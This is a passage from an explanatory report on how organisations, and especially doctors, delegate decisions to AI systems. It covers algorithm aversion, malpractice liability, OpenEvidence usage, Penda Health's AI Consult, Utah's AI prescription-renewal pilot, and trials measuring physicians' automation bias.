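It is hard to say how many firms are in this position, but AI is now widely used. A quarter of US businesses use it, and more than 60 per cent of those in computing and publishing, according to Census Bureau figures reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, 2026). *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Gallup, 2026) found that 53 per cent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, though only 16 per cent used it daily. The share of employees may be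 higher than the share of businesses partly because large employers are more likely to have adopted AI and some staff use their own tools.

*The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 37 per cent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, no more than before. The figure doesn't measure the size of the effect, so gains could still be growing among those companies. None of the three surveys distinguishes firms that let AI settle claims from firms that use it to tidy up emails. But if most companies see no effect on profit, fear of falling behind or curiosity probably explains more of the adoption than proven returns do. It also suggests that a typical firm has so far lost little profit by waiting for better systems.

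### Rivalry between states

Governments also add to the pressure to delegate decisions to AI. GSA presents its OpenAI agreement as support for the White House's AI Action Plan. Ministers who fear that another country will pull ahead have a reason to hurry their own departments and to see a slow check on each decision as a disadvantage.

There is little direct evidence that this fear leads ministries to delegate decisions. The nearest is a three-round survey of 272 AI experts by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, in which the experts could revise their ratings after reading each other's reasons. They put "competitive dynamics" level with dangerous AI capabilities at the top of 24 risks, with a mean severity of 3.49 out of 5. They gave it a 16.6 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe (for example, more than a million deaths or $100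 billion in damage) within five years if organisations and governments add no new safeguards.

The category covers companies as well as states, and it is more about rushing to develop and release AI systems than about using them in offices. The percentages are averages of opinion, which the researchers distinguish from real-world frequencies. Rivalry can also be a reason to regulate AI rather than to hurry. Rojas cited China, Russia and other hostile states in arguing for regulation that would let the United States use AI safely.

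### Distrust after a visible mistake

People can abandon an accurate system because they have seen it make a mistake. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants forecast either how well real business students had done on their course or how US states ranked by number of departing air passengers. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same data. Each participant saw the model's results, their own, both or neither, and then chose which set of forecasts would determine their bonus.

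The model forecast better than people in all five studies. On the airline task, people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Yet participants who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it beat the human forecaster. They lost confidence in the model after seeing it make relatively small mistakes, but mostly kept their confidence in a person after seeing larger ones. In the first study, relying on their own forecasts instead of the model's cost participants about 40 cents on an average bonus of $1.78.

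Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, then gave everyone the same advice (163 pounds, one pound below his actual weight) and let them revise their guesses. Participants moved 45 per cent of the way towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30 per cent when they thought it came from other people.

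The two findings are compatible. Logg and colleagues point out that Dietvorst and colleagues' participants tended to prefer the model until they saw it make mistakes. The experiments also made different comparisons, and people may trust an algorithm more than a stranger but still trust themselves more than either. So people will probably be receptive to a new system at first, but may stop trusting it after its first conspicuous failure.

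Both teams studied simple formulas and averages, but language models fail in less obvious ways. Someone who looks up a court case and finds that the model invented it will probably react as Dietvorst and colleagues describe, but an omission from a summary won't provoke that reaction if nobody notices it. The staff who use the system are usually the ones who see its errors, while the director who decides whether to keep it may see only the figures for time saved. Distrust is therefore an unreliable safeguard, because it can stop a good system after one embarrassing error and leave a worse one running.

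### Professional pride, installation and the public

Experts resist algorithmic advice more than other people do. In the last of Logg and colleagues' experiments, national security professionals who regularly made forecasts relied less on this advice than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. Dietvorst and colleagues likewise found that participants were more willing to bet on the model when it competed with someone else than when it competed with them. They suggest that aversion may be strongest among people the algorithm might replace, though they are cautious about comparing separate experiments.

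Professional identity is one explanation, since a doctor or analyst who defers to software gives up some of what makes her one. But ordinary overconfidence would produce the same results, and neither team set out to separate the two. Some people also like doing the work. In both the die game and the tax game, 74 per cent of Köbis and colleagues' participants said they would rather do the task themselves next time.

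Even when a licence is cheap, an organisation still has to fit the tool to its work. Mike Horton, a former acting chief AI officer at the US Department of Transportation, told FedScoop that a contractor needs a statement of work tied to what a particular agency does, because agencies use the same product for different things. A single government-wide contract may save money on purchasing but lose some of those savings if an agency has to deal with its vendor through GSA's contracting officers. The Library of Congress is short of people to help with AI projects. Its director of digital strategy says it often receives more proposals for AI experiments than it can support. A lack of staff can encourage delegation, but it can also slow it, because someone has to set the system up.

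Public opinion is less hostile to AI decision-making than organisations might fear. *In Praise of Computation* reports preliminary findings in which people split about evenly between a human and an algorithm as decision-maker, and many moved towards the algorithm when they learned something about it. In *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) re-analysed earlier experiments and found that patients preferred the human when both had the same record, but clearly preferred the AI when they knew it performed better. Others had read the same experiments as showing that patients always prefer a human. An organisation that can prove its system is accurate can therefore expect less public opposition than one that bought its system to save money.

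### Liability pushes both ways

A doctor may be liable for a misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation from an AI system, or for disregarding available information after rejecting a right one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls this a transitional problem. Negligence means falling below the customary standard of care, and doctors use AI too unevenly for either using it or not using it to be customary yet. In the survey *Generative artificial intelligence in medicine*, one British family doctor asked who would take the blame for an AI tool's mistakes, and another feared a lawsuit "for not doing a million tests that ChatGPT suggested".

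Legal scholars had expected fear of liability to discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this on a representative sample of 2,000 US adults. Each participant read about a patient with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI system to suggest a chemotherapy dose. The system recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with new US participants in 2023.

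| Dose the doctor gave | What the AI had advised | Rating in 2020 | Rating in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| Standard | Non-standard | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Non-standard | Non-standard | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Non-standard | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 |

In the 2020 survey, the AI's agreement raised a doctor's score by 1.22 points, whether the doctor gave the standard dose (from 4.55 to 5.77) or the non-standard dose (from 3.87 to 5.09). The treatment and the harm were the same in each comparison, so the difference directly measures how much an AI system protects a doctor from blame. By 2023, its agreement raised the score by 0.42 points for either dose.

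A doctor whose AI system recommends standard care therefore has a legal reason to accept the advice, because rejecting it means losing the protection of both the system's support and customary practice. If the system recommends something unusual, these two considerations favour opposite choices and roughly cancel out. Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. These doctors too thought it more reasonable to accept standard advice than to reject it (6.03 against 5.31).

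Jurors may judge a radiologist more harshly for missing an abnormality that an AI system found. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in cases where a radiologist had missed an abnormality. For a missed brain bleed, 56 per cent sided with the patient when the case did not mention AI, compared with 50 per cent when an AI system had also missed the bleed and nearly 75 per cent when the system had found it.

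These verdicts favour radiologists who agree with the AI system. Grayson Baird, a co-author of the research, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that a radiologist who doubts a flag can protect herself by ordering another scan, while the patient bears the anxiety and much of the cost. Legal risk therefore gives a hospital a reason to keep a person in the process, even though that person has an incentive to agree with the system.

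Hospitals can somewhat reduce the risk that jurors will find against a radiologist. In a later experiment with 282 mock jurors, a radiologist missed a bleed on a scan that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75 per cent found that she had failed in her duty when she read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, but the share fell to 53 per cent when she had also read it before seeing the AI's result. That protection requires an extra reading of every scan. Telling jurors how often the AI errs takes less work. When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, the share siding with the patient fell from half to a third once jurors knew how often the system wrongly clears a scan. This gives hospitals a selfish reason to measure their system's error rate, even where the review formula alone did not.

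All of these participants judged short written cases in which harm had occurred, without hearing opposing expert witnesses or deliberating as a jury. The two dosing experiments also assume that the hospital already uses AI. A hospital's lawyers might advise against buying a system because any warning that doctors ignored would become evidence, even though fear of creating such evidence would lead doctors to follow the system once it was in place.

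The pressure on doctors to follow AI advice could grow. Commentators cited in *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* expect that doctors may face liability for ignoring AI once it becomes part of standard care, and Tobia and colleagues predicted that the incentive to accept its advice would strengthen as its use spread. The drop from 1.22 to 0.42 points does not fit that prediction, although the two surveys recruited through different firms and the second is three years old. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol, which reports that NHS Resolution, the body that handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

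## How doctors use language models in patient care

OpenEvidence, an American service that answers clinical questions, is the best-documented case of doctors using a language model. A doctor types a question in ordinary language, often with details of the patient, and gets a written answer that cites medical journals. According to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026), anyone signing up needs the identification number that the US government issues to licensed health professionals. The core product is free because drug and device companies pay to advertise on it, so cost is no barrier to trying it, as with the US government's one-dollar deals.

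In October 2026, Vishal Patel, Anupam Jena and colleagues published the first large study of how doctors use AI in medicine, in the medical journal JAMA. They analysed about 271 million questions from 952,008 US clinicians, an average of 285 each, between January 2024 and June 2026. About 556,000 of the clinicians were physicians; the rest were nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265 over the period. Jena contrasts this with electronic health records, which doctors adopted slowly until government regulation pushed them to do so.

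Speed is probably the main reason doctors use language models. Common Sense Family Doctor's *How are clinicians utilizing AI to answer medical questions?* (2026) describes how, around 2000, John Ely and colleagues observed 103 family doctors and noted 1,101 questions that came up during patient care. The doctors looked for answers to only 399, and spent an average of less than two minutes on each. By 2022 online resources could answer 93 per cent of such questions, but in a study of 31 generalists about a third of the answers took more than five minutes to find, which is too long during an appointment.

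So doctors often use OpenEvidence for questions they would otherwise have guessed at or dropped. In those cases an imperfect answer may be an improvement, and a doctor could reasonably use the service without believing it is as reliable as a specialist.

### What the clinicians asked

Just over half of the questions (51.9 per cent) concerned a decision about a particular patient. Clinicians also asked for general medical knowledge, research papers, teaching materials and help with paperwork such as insurance appeals. About a third of physicians' questions were about treatment, and 13.9 per cent of questions were about diagnosis. Jeannot (2026) points out in *OpenEvidence* that most published evaluations of medical AI test diagnosis and exam questions. Little is therefore known about how reliably medical AI chooses a treatment or a dose, which doctors ask about more often.

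Depending on the specialty, between 35 and 88 per cent of questions fell outside the clinician's field. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) notes that a consultation helps most with these questions, but that the clinician is also least able to recognise a wrong answer to them. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, doctors often ask when $E$ is low.

The top of that range probably exaggerates the problem. It comes from emergency medicine, where doctors treat every kind of patient, so a question about a heart drug may be routine even if the study counts it as cardiology. The figure for surgeons is more worrying. 70 per cent of their questions were on non-surgical topics, and a surgeon who asks how to manage a patient's diabetes before an operation may know too little to check the answer. All of these percentages also depend partly on how accurately a language model sorted the questions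 by purpose and topic.

Younger doctors use OpenEvidence most. Physicians within ten years of graduation used it about 2.5 times as much as their share of the workforce would predict, and doctors still in specialist training used it 1.8 times as much. The Miami Herald describes an emergency doctor's overnight shift at Mount Sinai in New York. When a patient arrived with puzzling symptoms, the doctor's three junior colleagues, two of them medical students, were consulting OpenEvidence within seconds. He later learned that a third of the hospital's 9,000 doctors used it regularly.

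The JAMA study counts questions but does not assess the answers, so it cannot show how often OpenEvidence was right, whether doctors followed it or whether patients did better. It also cannot distinguish questions asked during an appointment from those asked while preparing for one. About 90 per cent of users return from one month to the next, which suggests that they find the service useful, but the editorial published with the study cautions that "engagement is not evidence of patient benefit". It also warns that a reference does not guarantee that the service has interpreted the source correctly or that the source applies to the patient.

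Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and the JAMA Network, which published it, licenses its journals' content to the company. These interests matter less because the study counted questions and did not test accuracy. There is little evidence on accuracy. In a 2025 study of only five patients, physicians rated OpenEvidence's recommendations highly but found that they mostly reinforced the doctors' existing plans. The journalist Simon Spichak reports on a disputed study in which general-purpose models outperformed OpenEvidence on benchmarks. He also finds a lack of independent evaluations of whether either kind of model improves patients' health.

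Martyniuk and McNeil (2026), in *OpenEvidence*, quote the company's description of its product as a copilot that helps doctors make "high-stakes decisions", while the company's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, calls it a search engine. Both descriptions can be accurate, depending on what a doctor asks. A doctor who asks for the latest guideline on blood pressure is on the first or second step of the ladder of delegation, where the system finds or summarises information. A doctor who describes a patient and asks what to prescribe is on the third step, where the system makes a recommendation. How much she delegates then depends on whether she already has a plan.

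### What American doctors say they use AI for

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest professional body for US doctors, surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and early February 2026. *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (O'Reilly, 2026) reports the AMA's headline figure of 81 per cent. The AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) shows that this figure combines the 72 per cent of respondents who used AI for at least one purpose with another 9 per cent who were unsure what their practice offered. The 72 per cent is the better measure of use. By that measure, use grew quickly, from 38 per cent in 2023 to 48 per cent in 2024 and 72 per cent in 2026.

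| Use in the doctor's practice | 2024 | 2026 | Nearest step on the ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of research and standards of care | 13% | 39% | 2 (summarises) |
| Discharge instructions, care plans, progress notes | 20% | 30% | 3 (recommends) |
| Billing codes, medical charts, visit notes | 21% | 28% | 3 |
| Summaries of a patient's chart | 12% | 28% | 2 |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% | 3 |
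| Translation | 14% | 18% | Hard to place |
| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% | 3 |

This report treats a draft as a recommendation because the doctor can accept or edit it. Translation is hard to classify because it doesn't determine a medical decision. But a doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language can't check the translation, so in practice it takes effect without review.

Most of these tasks are paperwork or reading, and fewer than one doctor in five used AI to help with diagnosis. US hospitalists, who look after patients in hospital wards, also described using AI mainly to supplement their own decisions (Bagla and colleagues, 2026). But a chart summary can still influence treatment, for instance by leaving out an old allergy.

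OpenEvidence's estimate that 40 per cent of US doctors use it every day, which O'Reilly repeats, looks too high for early 2026. Only 39 per cent of respondents to the AMA survey used any AI tool to summarise research or standards of care, and presumably not all of them did so daily, although some doctors may use OpenEvidence for other purposes. The survey's figures could also be too high, since taking part was voluntary and doctors interested in AI may have been more willing to answer.

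Most doctors (88 per cent) were at least mildly concerned about the loss of skills, but they worried much more about other people's skills than their own. Some 70 per cent were somewhat or very concerned about current medical students and trainees, compared with 40 per cent about their colleagues and 28 per cent about themselves. Doctors with less than ten years in practice were the most concerned about their own skills (35 per cent, compared with 21 per cent of those with more than 30 years). Judging by OpenEvidence's data, this early-career group also uses AI most. These concerns are opinions about what may happen, not measurements of skill.

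In the AMA survey, 88 per cent of doctors said it was important that a trusted body validates a tool's safety and effectiveness and keeps monitoring it. Yet hundreds of thousands of clinicians started using OpenEvidence when there were few independent evaluations of it. Many probably judged it by comparing its answers with what they already knew, which is a sensible test within their own field but does not work for the many questions outside it. This suggests that the tool spread more because it saved time than because it had been proven accurate.

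### A system that checks the clinician

Doctors using OpenEvidence usually ask before they decide. At Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, the clinician makes a decision first and a language model then looks for mistakes. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship, and who treat patients of every age with every kind of complaint. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how the tool, AI Consult, works during a visit:

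1. The clinician fills in the patient's electronic record, which has separate fields for the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medicines. When she finishes a field and moves on, the software sends the record so far to a language model.
2. The model also receives Penda's instructions, a summary of the relevant guidelines and examples of problems at each level of severity. It returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.
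3. Green means no concerns, and the clinician sees only a tick. Yellow means moderate concerns, and a bell appears that she can open or ignore. Red means a safety-critical problem, and she must read and acknowledge a pop-up before she can continue.
4. After a red alert she can change her decision or leave it as it is. If she changes it, the model checks the record again.

In one case, a red alert led a clinician to remove an unnecessary antibiotic from a prescription. She could have kept it, because clinicians always make the final decision.

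Penda learned from earlier versions of AI Consult that the timing of advice matters. The first version, in 2024, gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60 per cent of visits. For the second version, Penda tried checking the record only when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to reverse. Red alerts at first appeared whenever the patient's history was incomplete, and Penda had to make them less frequent because people start to ignore a system that interrupts them too often. It chose the model GPT-4o partly for speed, judging that a quick answer was more useful in a busy clinic than better reasoning from a slower model.

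To test the tool, Penda randomly gave half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to it from late January to mid-April 2025. The study compared 39,849 visits, and a panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of a random sample of 5,666.

Clinicians with AI Consult made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. Korom and colleagues calculate that the tool prevented a treatment error in one visit in every 14. The two treatment-error figures together imply that the panel found treatment errors in roughly 55 per cent of visits without AI Consult and 48 per cent with it. This is a large improvement for a tool that adds a few seconds to a visit, but at least by the panel's standards, clinicians who use it still make many mistakes.

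The panel saw only the written records. AI Consult prompts clinicians to fill gaps in those records, so part of the improvement may be better note-taking. The largest reduction, 32 per cent, was in errors in taking the patient's history, where a reviewer cannot tell whether the clinician failed to ask a question or only failed to record the answer. This is less of a problem for treatment errors, because a prescription on the record usually reflects what the clinician ordered.

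Patients reported no clear benefit. In follow-up calls, 3.8 per cent of those whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, against 4.3 per cent of the others, and chance could explain the difference. Fewer than 40 per cent of patients answered the call, and nearly all of those who did had improved, which left little room for the tool to help. The result therefore leaves open whether AI Consult made patients healthier. Penda's safety reports contained no case in which the tool's advice caused harm. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study, selected the rating panel and helped to analyse the results, and several of its staff are co-authors.

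How clinicians responded to the alerts is at least as relevant to delegation as the error rates. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the model's last check of some part of the record still found a serious problem. In the first month, this share was only slightly lower among clinicians who could see the alerts than among those for whom the software logged the alerts without displaying them. Penda reviewed the alerts, found them generally sound, and set out to make clinicians act on them. Colleagues coached clinicians each week, and managers gave each clinician a personal score and a ranking against their peers. The share left in red then fell substantially, and the tool's effect on errors grew.

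In effect, Penda measured its override rate, decided it was too high and brought it down. That was reasonable if the alerts were as good as its review suggested. But rightly rejecting a mistaken red alert counts against a clinician's score as much as ignoring a correct one. She still has the formal right to decide, but she now has a reason to follow the alert when she is unsure.

AI Consult is on the third step of the ladder, since it recommends and the clinician decides. Because clinicians write down their own plan first, they delegate less than a doctor who asks a chatbot what to do. They also seem to learn from it. The share of visits that triggered a red alert in the first place fell from 45 to 35 per cent during the study, so clinicians were avoiding the mistakes, or at least the alerts, before the system intervened.

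### AI prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has gone furthest towards letting an AI system make a medical decision alone. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), published on 6 January, announced the first state-approved US programme in which an AI system can legally take part in decisions to renew prescriptions. The system belongs to Doctronic, a health technology company. State and federal laws do not otherwise allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration signalled that it would not intervene.

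In Utah's pilot program, a patient who needs a refill asks Doctronic's AI system instead of a doctor. The system verifies the patient's identity, checks for reasons not to continue the drug and passes uncertain cases to a human clinician (Medical Economics, *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program*, 2026). It can renew a licensed professional's prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* bars it from issuing new prescriptions, changing treatment or handling controlled drugs. The approved list has about 190 medicines for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression.

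The agreement has three phases, and in the first a licensed physician must approve every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. News reports have often described the system as renewing prescriptions without a doctor, but that was not yet true in the pilot's first months. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) puts the number of patients under this initial physician review at 250. The pilot was still in its first phase in May 2026, so it was on the third step of the ladder. Once physicians stop approving renewals in advance, the system will be on the fifth step for every case that it does not pass to a human.

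In May, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and reviewing physicians agreed with those recommendations 91 per cent of the time, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. So in six or seven of every 100 requests, the system would have renewed a prescription that a physician would not. These disagreements were not necessarily dangerous. In an earlier update, the state said that Doctronic had rated the disagreements it analysed as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst, and that nobody had reported a serious safety incident.

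The sample was small, and the reviewing physicians worked for Doctronic. They were judging a recommendation the system had already made, so they may sometimes have agreed out of deference. Matt Pavelle, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that doctors were still in the loop but "the AI is still doing all the work". If he is right, Utah's physicians have already delegated much of the reasoning, although they still authorise each renewal. The state has begun an independent review.

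A sample of 250 patients is also too small to reliably reveal a rare danger. Even if the system made a seriously harmful mistake in 1 renewal in 100, there would be about an 8 per cent chance of seeing none in 250.

### What the system cannot see

Critics object that Doctronic's system does not have to consult the patient's full medical record. It can work from the patient's own answers and a pharmacy record of the medicines they have received. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy concedes in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that a full record might reveal failing kidneys, a recent pregnancy or a hospital doctor's decision to stop the drug. It also concedes that such information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers.

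The Office nevertheless advised against requiring access to the patient's record, mainly because ordinary renewals are often no better informed. Covering doctors approve queues of requests with little individual review, telehealth companies renew medicines for patients they have never met, and Utah already lets pharmacists give an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. By one estimate, 22 per cent of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider, and these patients may wait weeks or months for a first appointment. The Office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free video appointment, and note why if they decline.

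The comparison with existing practice is fair, and it shows how much a shortage of doctors, rather than confidence in the system, drives the pilot. A patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets while waiting for an appointment is at risk too. But the Office also argues that compulsory records would add little safety because the approved list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. In the same memo, it proposes requiring up-to-date laboratory results before the system renews the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and a blood test for patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone. Those drugs were on the list, so the list had not removed the need for records as fully as the Office claims.

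The memo also proposes taking flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, off the list and referring to a physician any patient on blood thinners who reports signs of bleeding. It would delete Doctronic's claim that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and, for renewal decisions, remove a cap on damages of $200 or six months' fees, whichever is greater. The cap would have kept the company's loss from a harmful renewal very small, so removing it would give Doctronic a stronger financial reason to keep physicians checking.

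The clinicians in charge of medical licensing in Utah say the state's AI prescription pilot blindsided them, according to *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (Medical Economics, 2026). *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July the board wanted the pilot halted. Utah expanded the experiment instead. By October it also included pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI, and two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

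## Whether a person who reviews AI advice still decides

The agreement rate in Utah's prescription pilot can't show how often the reviewing physicians deferred to the system. Several research teams have measured deference directly by giving doctors both right and wrong advice, mostly on written cases.

### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. People make an error of commission when they act on wrong advice, and an error of omission when they fail to act because the system gave no warning.

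*Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites an example of clinicians following wrong advice from older software that reads heart tracings. When the software wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10 per cent of cases led to unnecessary drug treatment.

At Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi, the AI Consult tool shows a green tick when it finds no problem. A clinician who meant to look up a dose might see the tick and move on, which would be an error of omission if the dose was wrong. Omissions are harder to study because a system's logs record the warnings that clinicians dismissed but not the warnings that the system should have given.

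### Why people check a reliable system less

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial control rooms. Designers automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable, and then ask the same operator to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Bainbridge pointed out that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it.

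A reviewer who checks 40 outputs a day will come across about four errors if the system is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If the error rate falls to 1 per cent, she will come across about two a week. On most days she will then find no errors, and she will learn that she could have skipped the checks.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed decades of such research in aviation, medicine and the military. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises their explanation, which attributes both complacency and automation bias to how people divide their attention. People with several tasks give less attention to the one that seems to need it least, so they skip checks most often when they are busy. Parasuraman and Manzey found the effect in experts as well as novices, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias.

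It makes some sense for doctors to check a reliable system less, since their time may do more good elsewhere. But people also defer more when an output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. For example, a doctor can easily confirm that a drug name is spelled correctly, but needs much longer to make the more important check that the drug suits a patient with three other illnesses.

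### Trials with planted errors

Qazi and colleagues tested this directly in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), later published in the journal NEJM AI. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written descriptions and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians could see the original, error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

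Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Both groups had sound advice on three of the cases, so if that advice helped them equally, the flawed advice lowered scores by about 28 points on each case where it appeared.

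Deference does not explain all of that loss. On the three altered cases, one group had a correct diagnosis to consult and the other did not. A physician who spotted every planted error and ignored it would probably still have scored lower than a colleague who could read the right answer. Separating the harm done by bad advice from the lack of good advice would take a third group with no AI, which the trial didn't have. (In a talk summary, *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?*, Qazi describes the comparison group as "unassisted", but it had ChatGPT's correct advice.)

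The trial was also small, the patients were fictitious, and half of the altered group's advice was wrong. Doctors would soon stop using a tool that was wrong so often. They might catch fewer errors in a better tool because they would not expect any, or more if long use had taught them where it tends to fail.

Experience offers some protection against wrong AI advice. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to sort mammograms into the standard categories of suspicion for breast cancer, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

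| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were correct, so a hospital with a reliable system might not notice how much its radiologists differ. Even the most experienced group misread more than half of the cases when the suggestion was wrong. These figures do not include radiologists reading without AI, and *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions that the evidence of harm from wrong suggestions comes from small or non-randomised studies.

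*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 46 physicians in dermatology answered each question before they saw any advice. They then saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. The physicians judged whether the citations supported CORA's answer and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. Over 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

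In 48 of those decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians abandoned their right answer in 15 of the 23 decisions where they thought at least one citation supported CORA's answer, and in 2 of the 25 where they thought none did. These numbers are small, and physicians who were already half persuaded may have been more likely to think the citations supported CORA. But the results give doctors who use OpenEvidence, which also cites journals, a reason to read the cited article before changing their minds.

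### Warning lights and explanations

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a possible remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and again planted serious errors in three. Half the physicians also saw two cues: ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes, and a traffic light for each recommendation.

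According to the trial plan registered by Lahore University of Management Sciences, three language models each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the average sets the colour of the light. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is higher, and green only if it is 100 per cent. Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

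The effect could therefore be large or barely useful, and the trial can't show which cue produced it. The traffic light is also automated advice, so the physician now relies on three more AI ratings. This helps only if the rating models detect errors that ChatGPT missed. The errors in the trial were probably easier to detect because the researchers wrote them into the advice. GPT-5.1, one of the three raters, may be much less likely to flag its own mistakes.

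Confidence ratings can also fail on unfamiliar patients. Maximin Lange, a researcher at King's College London, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that models gave their recommendations the same high confidence score for patients unlike any in their training data as for textbook cases.

Developers can instead have the model give reasons for its advice. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists each assessed 20 cases. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's advice as a single diagnosis, as a ranked list of five diagnoses with reasons, or as step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 points higher than those without AI. The other two formats brought no clear improvement.

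The list of possible diagnoses did worst when the model was wrong. Radiologists followed its top diagnosis in 63 to 80 per cent of those cases, compared with about 30 per cent when the model gave step-by-step reasoning. This is surprising, because doctors use such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. Perhaps radiologists who see a list assume that somebody has already weighed the alternatives.

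But the radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning may have done better mainly because their advice was more often right. GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases when it reasoned step by step, and its top diagnosis was right in 65 per cent when it gave a list. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, they found no significant benefit from the reasoning.

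### Doctors in consultations and screening

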